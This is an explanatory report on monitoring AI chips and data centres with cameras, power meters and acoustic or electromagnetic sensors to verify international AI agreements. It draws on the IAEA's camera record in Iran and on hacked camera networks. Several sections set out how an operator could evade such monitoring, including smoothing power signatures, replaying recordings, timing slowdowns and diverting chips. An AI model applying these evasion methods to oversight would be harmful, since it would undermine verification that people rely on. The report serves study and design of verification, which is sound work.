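# Monitoring AI hardware with cameras and electromagnetic or acoustic sensors, and the vulnerabilities this creates

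## What is being watched, by whom, and with which signals

Monitoring AI hardware means placing cameras and physical sensors around the specialized chips that train and run AI systems, so that an outsider can check how the owner uses them. The idea comes from AI governance and borrows from arms control. If two rival states, or a regulator and a company, agree on rules for large AI systems, such as a safety test before release or a halt to further training, each side will want evidence that the other is complying. Chips are convenient to watch because AI at the largest scale needs thousands of them running for months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists six ways to check such rules. Three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work), one uses security features inside the chips, and two use separate devices. These devices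 are either network taps, which copy or fingerprint the data passing through a cable, or sensors that measure physical quantities such as power draw.

Separate devices appeal to an outsider who may not trust the company that designed the chips or the factory that made them. A power meter is simpler and can be attached to existing cables, but it gives only indirect evidence of what a chip computes. Baker and colleagues expected such devices to remain possible to circumvent until research made substantial progress, and in 2025 nobody had yet built or stress-tested many of them.

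### The two parties

The *operator* owns or runs the monitored hardware. It may be a company, or a government accountable for the companies on its territory. Many papers call it the "prover", a term from computer security. The *verifier* checks whether the operator follows the agreed rules, and may be a government body or a third party.

The verifier and the operator do not trust each other, so it matters who controls what. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) sets out this division for a power meter. The verifier installs and owns the meter, chooses how often it takes readings, and can find traces of any tampering on inspection. The operator controls everything behind the meter: which jobs run and when, what else shares the building, and the wiring and batteries between the chips and the meter. The paper also assumes that the operator knows the detection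 method and the threshold for raising an alarm, but does not know the random noise in the readings and cannot forge it. Assuming this much knowledge favours the operator, but it is right to do so because a method that relies on secrecy fails once somebody leaks it.

### From chip to site

Most large AI systems run on graphics processing units, or GPUs. *Hardware*, a page in NVIDIA's manual for its DGX GB200 system, describes a rack that contains 72 GPUs and draws about 120 kilowatts. The rack holds 18 flat drawers called compute trays, each with four GPUs and two conventional processors, and nine trays of switches that let the GPUs exchange data.

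Much of what an inspector could reach is at the back of the rack, including the cable cartridges, the coolant inlets and manifolds, and the bus bar, a metal rail that carries direct current at about 50 volts to every tray. Heavy cables called power whips run from a panel outside the rack to its power shelves, which convert alternating current to direct current. *System Hardware & Components*, NVIDIA's description of the later GB300 rack, distinguishes two kinds of route for outgoing data, "east-west" between compute trays and "north-south" to storage and the outside world. Newer designs give a clamp-on sensor fewer loose wires to attach to. According to StorageReview, the compute trays of NVIDIA's 2026 Vera Rubin rack have no internal cables, fans or hoses, and slide onto connectors in the rack.

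*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) gives a rare first-hand account of a whole Meta site, with 83,000 GB200 GPUs drawing on a 150-megawatt supply. The site has five buildings with four data halls each, and every hall has three main switchboards. These feed smaller switchboards, which feed power panels rated at 197.5 kilowatts, and the panels feed the racks directly. Each rack holds 36 GPUs and has a power budget of about 49 kilowatts, so one panel supplies three or four racks. A main switchboard supplies about 1,400 GPUs on average.

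Where the verifier measures power determines how many chips each reading combines. Baker and colleagues note that a few standard electricity meters might cover a whole data center, while precise readings from each chip could mean redesigning the server to fit thousands of small measuring devices. Meta already meters its racks through circuits in their power supplies. Those readings belong to the operator, are consistently too high, and are each averaged over a full second. They are good enough for managing a power budget, but the averaging is a serious defect for finding out what the chips are doing.

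### What a sensor might establish

A verifier can put three different questions to its equipment, and evidence that settles one may be useless for another.

One purpose of monitoring is to check that the hardware is still there and unaltered. An operator might ship chips to an undeclared site, or swap or modify them in place. Someone has to handle the hardware to do any of this, so a camera taking occasional pictures may catch it. Nuclear inspectors have long used cameras in this way.

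*Is the monitoring equipment intact?* Tampering in the wider sense includes interfering with the cameras and meters or bypassing them. Even a working power meter will understate a rack's power use if a hidden cable or an unmetered generator also feeds the rack. Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting for both and comparing the metered power with the cooling equipment and the heat output.

The hardest of the three questions is what the hardware is doing. A chip's *workload*, the job it is running, might be training a model or answering users (*inference*). No simple measurement gives a chip's rate of computation. Baker and colleagues cite estimates that the share of a chip's capacity in productive use ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the quality of the software. Any answer also depends on the other two questions, because a power meter can't show what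 a chip is doing if the chip has left the building or if the meter has been bypassed and is measuring a different load.

### The physics of side channels

A chip computes by switching transistors on and off, and each switch moves a little electric charge, so the chip draws more current when more of it is busy. Large multiplications keep most of a GPU busy. When the GPU is waiting for data from another machine, much of it is idle and the current drops.

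The current also produces the other signals. It creates a magnetic field around the wire that strengthens and weakens as the current does. Rapid changes in the current produce radio waves. They also create electrical forces that make some components vibrate in the circuits that hold the chip's voltage steady. *RSA Key Extraction via Low-Bandwidth Acoustic Cryptanalysis* (Genkin, Shamir and Tromer, 2013) showed that the resulting high-pitched whine carries information about the software running. Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat. Lenovo lists 118 kilowatts of heat leaving its GB300 rack through liquid and 18 kilowatts through air. Engineers call these by-products *side channels* when they carry information about the computation.

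The signals differ a good deal in how much detail they preserve. Metal and coolant take time to warm, so temperature readings blur rapid changes in activity. Sound is faster but still coarse. Ordinary microphones pick up vibrations below 20,000 per second and ultrasonic ones up to a few hundred thousand, while a processor executes billions of instructions per second. Genkin and colleagues point out that individual instructions can't be picked out this way. Sound reveals only the broad pattern of activity.

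During training, thousands of GPUs work on the same model, repeatedly calculating, stopping to exchange results, and starting again. Because they do this in unison, the swings in their power draw add up across a site. In *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), the high-power phase takes up 55% to 80% of each cycle. Kimpson and colleagues model the cycle as repeating roughly once a second. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPU power can swing from peak to idle within milliseconds. Inference has no shared cycle, since requests arrive and finish at different times.

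Operators can remove this beat, and they have legitimate reasons to do so because power swings can damage electrical equipment. Meta's engineers wrote software that fills the pauses with dummy calculations, which draw up to about 800 watts per GPU. Ardestani and colleagues report that it eliminated the training pulses on a region-scale cluster and reduced the application's performance by less than 3%. NVIDIA also advertises 20 times more energy storage in its Vera Rubin rack to keep power steady. A verifier with a meter upstream of such equipment may detect no beat, and cannot conclude from its absence that the operator is hiding anything.

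### Sampling, noise and mistakes

A sensor's *sampling rate* is the number of readings it takes per second, in hertz (Hz). To register a repeating pattern correctly, a sensor must take more than two readings per cycle. If a training run repeats 0.9 times a second and a meter reads once a second, each reading falls at a slightly different point in the cycle, and the record shows a false slow wave that repeats every ten seconds. In simulated data, Kimpson and colleagues found that a meter reading at 2 Hz was fast enough for their detector, provided that each reading averaged over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second, as Meta's power supplies do, weakened the training signal about a hundredfold, because the high and low phases nearly cancel. A probe on a single GPU's supply cable can take ten million readings a second, but the verifier then needs access to that cable.

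The *signal-to-noise ratio* compares the power of the pattern the verifier is looking for with the power of everything else in the recording. Engineers often state it in decibels, where each 10 decibels is a factor of ten. For a microphone, the noise comes from cooling and power equipment. A reporter for Tom's Hardware guessed that the sound level inside an NVIDIA laboratory was 80 to 90 decibels. For a power meter, the noise is mostly other computation. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, ordinary fluctuations from inference exceeded the meter's own electronic noise about ten-thousandfold at the frequencies of interest, so a more precise meter would hardly help. The meter's distance from the chip matters more. An 800-watt swing in one GPU's power is obvious on that GPU's own cable, but it changes the total at a switchboard carrying 2.5 megawatts by only 0.03 percent.

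Noise sometimes resembles a signal, so the verifier has to choose a threshold for raising an alarm. Raising the threshold reduces *false alarms*, in which an honest operator is flagged, but increases *missed detections*, in which a real violation goes unnoticed. Kimpson and colleagues simulated many recordings that contained no large training run and set the threshold so that 1% of them exceeded it. At that setting, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs whose operators made no effort to hide them.

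If a site like Meta's had a meter on each of 60 main switchboards, and each meter gave a verdict every five minutes, the system would produce 17,280 verdicts a day. If one switchboard carried forbidden training for an hour, the detector would flag 11 or 12 of the 12 five-minute periods in that hour. It would also flag about 173 innocent periods that day, so even with those low error rates, roughly 15 in every 16 alarms would be false.

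Requiring more evidence before accusing anyone reduces false alarms. When Kimpson and colleagues combined readings over a whole day, they could cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% per run and still catch 87% of runs that used the best hiding strategy they had found. With 60 switchboards, that would mean a false alarm about every 17 days. But a test that needs a day of readings is unlikely to catch an operator who trains for one hour and stops.

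### How monitoring can go wrong

The devices themselves create weaknesses of three kinds.

One risk is that the sensor stream reveals secrets. The detail that distinguishes training from inference may also disclose something about the model, the data or the code. *Physical Key Extraction Attacks on PCs* recounts how attackers have spent two decades extracting secret encryption keys from smart cards and similar small devices by measuring their power consumption. The operator bears this risk, which grows with the quality of the sensor, so the operator and the monitoring party are at odds over every increase in sampling rate.

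The verifier worries that *somebody will falsify the stream*. An operator might replay an old, genuine recording as if it were live, or leave the sensor alone and change the computation it measures. Baker and colleagues suggest that an operator might squeeze an AI job into fewer chip-hours while preserving its expected physical signature, freeing the remaining hours for undeclared work. Cryptographic proof that a reading came from the right meter would not reveal this, because the reading is authentic.

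The third weakness is that *the device becomes a route in or out*. A camera or meter puts foreign electronics next to some of the most valuable computers in the world. Baker and colleagues warn that its maker could hide functions in it for espionage or sabotage, and they recommend simple, jointly vetted designs with no internet connection, partly so that nobody can send a command to many devices at once. The operator might also use a monitoring device's own link to move data past the network taps.

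### The covert adversary

The defenses needed depend on what a cheating operator fears. A *covert adversary* is an operator who will cheat only if the chance of being caught is low. Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell introduced the idea in cryptography in 2007. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) applies it to AI hardware. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. An attacker in ordinary computer security can fail many times with little consequence and needs to succeed only once, but a state that wants to keep the benefits of an agreement it has signed loses the first time the verifier catches it.

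This makes imperfect checks much more useful, because they accumulate. If a fraction *p* of the devices at a site conceal something forbidden, and an inspector examines *n* of them at random without missing anything in those examined, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 1% of devices altered, 100 examinations give a 63% chance and 300 give 95%. MIRI adds that the verifier could keep the full sensitivity of its sensors secret, so that the operator never knows which attempts are safe. This gives less assurance than the approach of Kimpson and colleagues, which assumes that the operator knows the detector completely. Secrecy may still be a reasonable extra layer, but an agreement should not depend on it.

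The argument has two limits. A detection defeats the operator only if others believe it, and if the system raises false alarms every few weeks, an accused operator can plausibly blame the equipment. The argument also offers little reassurance about the operator's own secrets. A verifier caught spying may lose the agreement, but it keeps what it has already copied, so a single successful theft is still enough to do harm.

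## Design studies of where cameras and sensors would go

Several researchers have proposed where to put cameras and sensors around AI chips, based on nuclear inspections, expert interviews and ordinary data-center practice. None of them reports installing a device at an AI site.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

The most detailed plan for cameras comes from Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Baker asked whether methods that states had already accepted for nuclear weapons could keep track of every advanced AI chip. Under the hypothetical treaty in this plan, states declare the location and unique identifier of each chip. They may keep chips only in factories, data centers, storage sites and facilities that destroy old hardware, or in transit between these places for a limited time. An operator could divert chips at any of these stops, so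 Baker puts cameras at most of them:

- In data centers and storage sites, cameras watch for people removing or altering chips.
- In rooms that supposedly hold no chips, cameras check that nobody stores any there. Simple video and audio equipment could also pick up the construction of a secret room.
- In transit, cameras travel with the shipment, alongside GPS devices.
- Where old chips go for destruction, unattended equipment and inspectors watch the process, so that an operator can't report chips as melted and keep them.

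Random inspections supplement the cameras. To check for diversion, inspectors name a random sample of the chip identifiers a site has reported, and the operator has to produce those chips. An operator might claim to have just shipped them elsewhere, so Baker would require sites to hold every chip for a minimum period. To check for tampering, inspectors examine chips chosen in the same way.

Baker counts three layers of defense against tampering at declared sites: tampering inspections, video surveillance, and human sources such as staff interviews and tips. Baker thinks only some of the plan's layers are likely to catch at least 90% of attempts. These include tampering inspections combined with checks for hidden chips, but not video surveillance.

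Baker says the plan is "not a policy suggestion". It shows that inspection methods that have worked before could be extended to chips. The plan leaves out how an inspector would recognize an altered chip, and Baker lists methods for checking hardware among the preparations states still have to make.

### Doors, racks and cables

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concentrates on the data center. Everything entering or leaving would pass through entrances that both sides monitor, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed for missile factories in the START treaty. Data centers already have fences and cameras, which Scher and Thiergart think would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them. Inside, they expect inspectors to install their own cameras, pointed at the chips, instead of relying on the operator's.

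Cameras aimed at the chips could also show whether anyone has changed the cabling. This would support one of the report's more promising ideas, in which inspectors would divide a data center into "pods" of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to everything else. Chips that train a model together must exchange a lot of data, but answering users in text requires little. A pod could therefore serve users but would be too isolated to contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors would check the network equipment and use cameras to confirm that nobody rewires it, without needing access to the operator's code.

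Used this way, a camera gives evidence of what the hardware is doing, or at least of what it cannot do. Restricting the hardware to slow connections might also rule out permitted work with images or video, and developers may learn to train over slower links.

Scher and Thiergart rate each mechanism for feasibility and estimate how long it would take to design and put in place:

| Mechanism | Feasibility | Time needed |
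|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' own cameras inside data centers | High | Under 1 year |
| Jointly monitored entrances | High | Under 2 years |
| Sensors for chip activity, such as power draw | High | 1–3 years |
| Tamper-evident chips, including seals and video surveillance | High | 1–5 years |
| Tamper-proof chips, which stop working if someone interferes with them | Medium | 1–5 years |

A "High" score in this table means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical obstacle to building the proposed system, not that the system would catch a determined cheat. The estimates also assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. Scher and Thiergart call these assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of the figures. Nearly every camera and sensor proposal scores "High", so the scores give little help in choosing between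 them. The time estimates are more informative, and cameras do better on them.

Sensors take longer partly because so many are needed. Scher and Thiergart put the world's stock of high-performance AI chips in the low millions in 2024, and thought that producing enough sensors could take from many months to a couple of years. Cameras and inspections could start "almost immediately", according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the report. But they require physical access to data centers, and therefore a tighter and more detailed agreement than remote methods.

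### Who sees the pictures

Baker and colleagues suggest following nuclear practice by using tamper-evident cameras that inspectors check on site. They suggest the same for power meters, whose logs inspectors would read under the owner's supervision. The operator then needs no permanent outgoing data link, but the verifier may not learn of a violation until the next visit.

In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) proposed tamper-evident cameras that third parties could access, used alongside verifiable controls on who enters the building and *attestation*, in which a chip proves cryptographically that it is genuine and has the latest security updates. Aarne, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued that operators would have commercial reasons to want such a system, because they could prove to customers and regulators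 that a site was secure from moment to moment. Aarne said that many of the parts existed but nobody had standardized them, and that governments can't mandate or negotiate over something that lacks a precise specification. Aarne did not specify whether outsiders would watch live or how much they would see.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, come closer to a specification. Their question is narrower, namely whether American chips sold abroad are still where the buyer said they would be. They ask for cameras with these features:

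- Each camera holds a cryptographic certificate in its hardware, so that an auditor can tell which device produced the footage.
- It stamps the footage with the time and place.
- It stands within view of at least one other camera, which would record any attempt to block or tamper with it.

Laser scanners would also detect movement across a virtual perimeter, so someone who used AI to generate a false live picture would have to deceive the scanners too. Auditors would ask staff to do unscripted things during a live session.

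The cameras built for nuclear inspectors are not sold commercially. Avellar and Grunewald found an off-the-shelf model with suitable certificates, but could not confirm that it records the time and place.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of remote video as medium and that of on-site inspection as high, although on-site inspections can fail too. A 2026 American indictment alleges that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers stood in for servers that had already left. Even a camera that no one had tampered with would have sent genuine footage of those replicas. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to probe the equipment and confirm that it works. A stronger but slower check is to have a powered-on chip prove its identity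 cryptographically.

### A meter on every chip, or one per rack

Baker and colleagues propose sensors that record power draw, temperature or electromagnetic signals to help show which jobs a server is running, since a camera cannot. The operator would report its *declared work*, the jobs it says it has run. The verifier would estimate from the sensor readings how much computing the chips did, and check whether the declared work accounts for nearly all of it. Undeclared work might make the declared jobs seem unnecessarily slow, make the chips use more power than those jobs need, or produce readings whose detailed pattern does not match those jobs.

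To estimate computation precisely, the verifier might need one sensor for every chip, which means making and installing millions of them. Baker and colleagues say one per rack could be enough if the verifier accepts larger errors. A meter on a chip's own power supply measures only that chip, so the verifier just needs to know how efficiently the chip turns electricity into computation. A rack meter also measures the power used by conventional processors and network switches, which the verifier has to estimate and subtract. Any error in that estimate carries over into the estimate of computation.

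Baker and colleagues do not quantify this loss of precision, but the Meta site with 83,000 GPUs gives an idea of the scale. Measuring each rack there instead of each GPU would reduce the number of sensors from 83,000 to about 2,300. If the verifier overestimated the power used by other equipment by 5% of each rack's total, it would wrongly subtract about as much power across the site as Meta budgets for 4,150 GPUs. Baker assumed that a serious violation would need between 10,000 and 100,000 chips for a year, so three sites with the same error could conceal a violation at the low end of that range. Random errors in different racks would largely cancel out, but a consistent error would add up, and an operator who discovered it could exploit it.

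An operator who knew when a reading was due could slow the chips down just beforehand. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring at random times, or so often that slowing the chips for every reading would be impractical.

Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone can distinguish training from inference, because a well-funded operator could run training 20% slower to make it look like inference. They propose giving an inspector temporary access to the code. The inspector would confirm that the chips are running a permitted job and record their power draw at the same time. The verifier would then compare later readings against this *reference recording*. This would make the sensors more trustworthy, but the operator would have to reveal some code, and a large part of the appeal of external sensors was that they avoided this.

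Baker and colleagues think that external devices, even at their best, suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. They expect that share to be easiest to tolerate in the early years of an agreement. The same percentage becomes more dangerous as the total number of chips grows and developers learn to achieve the same capabilities with fewer of them.

### What random inspections add

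Inspectors cannot examine every chip, but they can check a random sample. If a share *p* of the devices has been altered, *n* random checks will find at least one altered device with probability *P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, provided every check is reliable. With 1% altered, 300 checks give about a 95% chance of finding one, and that chance is about the same at a site with 80,000 chips as at one with 8,000. If only 0.1% are altered, inspectors need about 3,000 checks for the same chance.

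Baker rearranged the formula to estimate the cost of a worldwide system. If a violation needs *M* chips out of a total of *N*, the number of checks required is

*n* = log(1 − *P*) / log(1 − *M*/*N*)

Baker assumed a deliberately high total of 2.5 billion chips. To have a 90% chance of detecting a violation involving 10,000 chips, inspectors would have to examine about 580,000 chips a year. For a violation involving 100,000 chips, they would have to examine about 58,000. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, verified 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020, and Baker estimated that its inspectors also examined about 140,000 items a year during inventories. Examining 580,000 chips would therefore be a few times the nuclear workload, a large but not unreasonable amount of inspection. Baker warns that these are rough calculations, not robust predictions.

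This result depends heavily on every check being reliable. If inspectors recognize only half of the altered chips they examine, 300 checks give a 78% chance of detection instead of 95%. If they recognize one in ten, the chance falls to 26%, and if they cannot recognize the alteration at all, it is zero however many chips they check.

The formula also assumes that the operator cannot change anything between when inspectors choose a chip and when they examine it. With an hour's warning, an operator might replace an altered chip with a clean one. Cameras can record the swap, and they keep recording during the weeks between visits. Inspections can find chips altered before the cameras were installed or out of their view, and they also let the verifier examine the cameras.

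Random inspections and cameras are also strong against different kinds of cheating. Suppose an operator alters 83 of Meta's 83,000 GPUs, or 0.1%. An inspector who checks 300 at random has only a 26% chance of finding one. But somebody had to handle the hardware 83 times, and if a camera had just a 5% chance of catching each alteration, the chance of catching at least one would be almost 99%. This calculation assumes that the chances are independent, which may well be false for cameras. Random inspections protect against failures such as a permanent blind spot or one successful replay of an old recording, which could hide all 83 alterations from the cameras at once.

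### Are cameras a supplement or a necessity?

Baker and colleagues list cameras among 15 supplementary methods of verifying an agreement, alongside satellite images and financial audits, and not among their six main methods. A method is supplementary if its scope is too limited to complete any of their verification tasks, or if an operator could clearly get around it even when the verifier implements it well. They do not say which reason applies to cameras. For the main methods, they could outline a plausible defense against every evasion they had thought of.

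A stricter 2026 design for verification between rival states, built around network taps, requires cameras, other sensors or guards to monitor the equipment continuously for as long as it is in use. It argues that seals and tamper-evident enclosures help, but that nobody is likely to be able to guarantee them soon against a state whose abilities are unknown. Such a state could buy copies of the equipment and practice in private until an attack worked reliably.

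Much of this disagreement arises because the two views address different questions. Baker and colleagues ask what a camera can establish by itself, which is not very much, because it cannot identify a computation. The stricter view concerns whether the other devices can be trusted without a camera. A power meter proves little if the operator was free to open it. Baker and colleagues partly accept this, since they also suggest using tamper-evident cameras to protect both the chips and the measuring devices.

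The designs still differ on what the rest of the monitoring system depends on. Baker and colleagues would protect the monitoring devices mainly with trusted suppliers, joint vetting and tamper-evident enclosures, and inspectors would open a random sample of the enclosures. They describe their six methods as largely independent, so that each could in principle verify compliance if the others failed. But if enclosures can't be trusted without continuous observation, network taps and power meters both depend on the same cameras or guards, and an operator who defeated those could undermine both methods at once.

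For now, it is safer to plan around the stricter view. Baker and colleagues themselves list tamper-proof server enclosures among the unsolved engineering problems, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that tamper-evident chips could take up to five years. Until somebody shows that an enclosure can withstand tampering by a capable state, a verifier should not count network taps and power meters as two independent chances of catching a cheat.

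## Field experience with inspection cameras and hacked camera networks

Cameras have a much longer record of use than the other devices in these proposals. IAEA inspectors have relied on them for decades to check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Companies, cities and households have also connected large numbers of ordinary cameras to the internet, and activists, criminals and intelligence services have broken into many of them.

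### How an IAEA camera works

Inspectors cannot stay at every nuclear site all year. Between visits, cameras help preserve *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken record showing that the material inspectors measured last time has not moved since. According to the IAEA's 2011 handbook *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*, the camera's view has to cover the whole area of interest, and the camera has to take pictures often enough to catch a moving item at least twice, so that an inspector can tell which way it went.

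The right interval between pictures depends on how quickly someone could remove the material. *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016) gives a range from one second to ten minutes or more, with the longer intervals used in stores where moving anything takes a crane. Shorter intervals fill a camera's memory card sooner. One of the agency's older cameras could store 150,000 pictures on a card, enough for nearly three years at one picture every ten minutes but for less than two days at one per second.

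By August 2025 the IAEA had almost finished replacing its old cameras with a newer generation, based largely on the DCM-C5 camera. *The NGSS, an Overview and Discussion* (2012), a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, describes how this camera protects a picture from the moment it is taken.

The camera's first protection is a sealed core that holds the image sensor, the critical electronics and the secret cryptographic keys. If anyone opens the core, the camera destroys the keys. An intruder can still smash or steal the camera, but cannot use it to keep producing pictures that pass as genuine. Technicians from outside the agency can replace parts around the core without gaining access to the keys.

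The camera and the equipment rack that collects its pictures each have a backup battery, so cutting the electricity to a room doesn't immediately stop the recording.

*Data authentication* is cryptographic proof that a picture came from a given camera and has not been changed since. The camera calculates a short digest of each picture and signs it with a unique private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. The inspectorate issues the certificates that link each public key to a particular camera, so an operator cannot substitute a different camera unnoticed. The scheme should also expose deleted, inserted or replayed pictures.

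The camera signs each picture and then encrypts it, so a thief who takes the memory card cannot see the pictures. The camera keeps one copy, a unit in the rack stores another, and a pair of mirrored drives stores a third. Inspectors collect the recordings on site or receive them over a secure link. In 2023 the IAEA monitored 165 facilities remotely.

Finally, inspectors review the pictures using software that decrypts them, checks the signatures and picks out those in which something has moved. They compare these with what the facility says it was doing at the time. *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)*, by Moeslinger, Smejkal and colleagues, describes this review as laborious and presents a successor to software that inspectors had used for more than two decades. The agency has also begun using deep learning to find relevant pictures. By mid-2025 it had authorized the method at seven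 facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan, and it reports that the method saves inspectors substantial time.

This cryptography protects the picture only after light has passed through the lens, so a camera will sign a picture of a photograph that somebody has placed in front of it. In 2011, the agency was developing a laser rangefinder to detect objects placed in front of the lens. The agency's main protection is to use more than one device. Where material is hard to reach, it often covers each plausible removal route with two devices, such as a camera and a seal, so that no single failure or trick would defeat both.

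### What missing pictures mean

The IAEA had about 1,000 cameras at 170 sites in 2011 and over 1,400 in 2016. The number has hardly changed since then. The agency maintained nearly 1,400 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

Inspection cameras rarely break down. The IAEA reports availability above 99.9% for its cameras, radiation detectors, electronic seals and other unattended systems in the year to mid-2025. It calculates availability as one minus the ratio of system failures to system uses. This is good evidence of reliability, but it doesn't measure how often an operator has deceived a camera, because a camera that recorded a convincing fake would count as working normally.

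When footage is missing, inspectors do not conclude that the state has cheated. If the lights go out for long enough, for example, the IAEA treats the surveillance as "inconclusive", so it installs battery-powered lamps as a backup. Inspectors can turn to a second device, if there is one that still works. Otherwise they have to check the material itself. In *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026), the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, described the first job on returning to Iran as checking whether the seals were intact and whether any material was missing.

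Recounting works well for a *stock*, such as uranium in sealed containers. If all the containers are present and their contents match the records, a monitoring gap of several months may do little lasting damage. Recounting works much less well for a *flow*, such as a workshop's output, because inspectors cannot count products already moved to an unknown place.

In Ukraine, the war has kept inspectors from reaching some facilities, and the IAEA credits its unattended equipment, including cameras, with helping to preserve continuity of knowledge there, as it was designed to do. In Iran, the government ended much of the monitoring.

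### What the agency lost in Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers gave the IAEA unusually broad access. CNN's *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026) lists seals, cameras, sensors and daily inspections among the deal's measures. The agency could monitor both Iran's uranium and the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich it. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits in 2019.

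In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the deal's extra monitoring measures. As a compromise, Iran and the agency agreed that the cameras would keep recording, but Iran would hold the recordings until the United States lifted sanctions. Inspectors could service the cameras without seeing what they had recorded. This must have seemed a reasonable way to buy time, since a later agreement would have let the agency see everything recorded in the meantime.

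That June, saboteurs attacked a centrifuge-parts workshop at Karaj. The attack destroyed one of the agency's four cameras there and badly damaged another, and Iran removed all four. When inspectors later examined the remains, the destroyed camera's storage device was missing. Iran said it was investigating whether the attackers had used the cameras. The IAEA categorically rejected the idea, and nobody has published evidence for it. In December 2021, Grossi showed reporters a camera of the same type. He also had to defend the agency against suggestions that it had not restored enough of its monitoring, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief shows off Iran-style nuke monitoring camera*.

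In June 2022 the agency's Board of Governors criticized Iran for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Iran responded by removing 27 cameras and other equipment installed under the 2015 deal. It left about 40 cameras required by its older, more basic safeguards agreement. The agency reinstalled some cameras in 2023. Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Affirms Reinstalling Surveillance Cameras in Iran* reported work at several sites, though the agency would not say how many cameras were involved. Iran continued to withhold the recordings.

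Even if Iran had handed over every recording, there would have been none from the workshops for the months after it removed the cameras. The agency concluded that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges and could not restore it.

The loss was much smaller for uranium, because inspectors kept visiting the declared enrichment plants and measuring the material. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60% when Israel attacked in June 2025, of which the agency had verified 432.9 kilograms. The report gives no current figure for centrifuges, because inspectors have had no access to the workshops since February 2021.

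The attacks then ended access to the uranium too. The agency withdrew its inspectors at the end of June 2025. An article from Georgia Tech reports that Iran also removed cameras from its centrifuge halls, but inspectors have not returned to the bombed plants, so they could not have confirmed this. Inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites by November 2025, according to Grossi's statement to the Board that month (IAEA, 2025). Further American and Israeli attacks on February 28, 2026 stopped inspections again.

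Between then and early June, the agency got into only one declared facility, the nuclear power station at Bushehr. It could not say where Iran's enriched uranium was. Satellite pictures had shown regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the most highly enriched material, but not what the vehicles carried. An interim peace accord in June raised hopes of wider access. But on November 13, Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the bombed facilities. According to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack.

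Reuters also reported growing concern about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 but has never allowed the agency to inspect. Cameras at other declared sites could not have monitored it. Baker found the same weakness in past nuclear inspections. An older system that concentrated on declared facilities repeatedly missed secret ones, while the strongest systems had no known major failures. The stronger nonproliferation system depends on an additional agreement that gives inspectors access to locations beyond declared facilities. Iran stopped applying that agreement in February 2021, when it also cut back camera monitoring.

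Iran did not need to fool the IAEA's cameras because it could remove them openly and accept the political consequences, so its case does not show that anyone can fool them. The case is a problem for the covert-adversary argument, because an operator fears detection only if other states will respond, and here they responded slowly. The Board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026, more than four years after Iran removed the 27 cameras. The Board's formal finding against Iran, from June 2025, rested on undeclared nuclear material and sites, not on the cameras. A large AI training run takes months, so an operator could finish several before a similar process ended.

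### What intruders have seen through ordinary cameras

Verkada, an American company, sells security cameras that customers manage through its online service. In March 2021 activist hackers broke into that service. Bloomberg reported that they had found an administrator's user name and password exposed on the internet. The account gave them access to about 150,000 cameras in hospitals, schools, jails and companies. They saw patients, prisoners, and the workers in a Tesla warehouse in Shanghai. They could also run their own software on the cameras, which might have given them a way into customers' networks.

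Verkada traced the intrusion to a server that its support staff used to maintain customers' cameras. It found that the hackers had taken video or images from 97 customers over about two days. The larger, better-known number describes how much one account could reach. That number is more worrying for anyone designing a monitoring system, because Verkada's service let a single administrator access every camera, so the hackers did not have to defeat each one separately.

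States have since used hacked cameras for military purposes. In May 2025, security agencies from the United States and ten allied countries accused a Russian military intelligence unit of targeting cameras at border crossings, rail stations and military sites to track aid shipments into Ukraine. About four-fifths of the more than 10,000 targeted cameras in the agencies' sample were in Ukraine, and most of the rest were in neighboring countries. The agencies did not say how many of the attempts succeeded. They blamed weak or default passwords and outdated software, and advised owners to install updates, restrict remote access and change the passwords.

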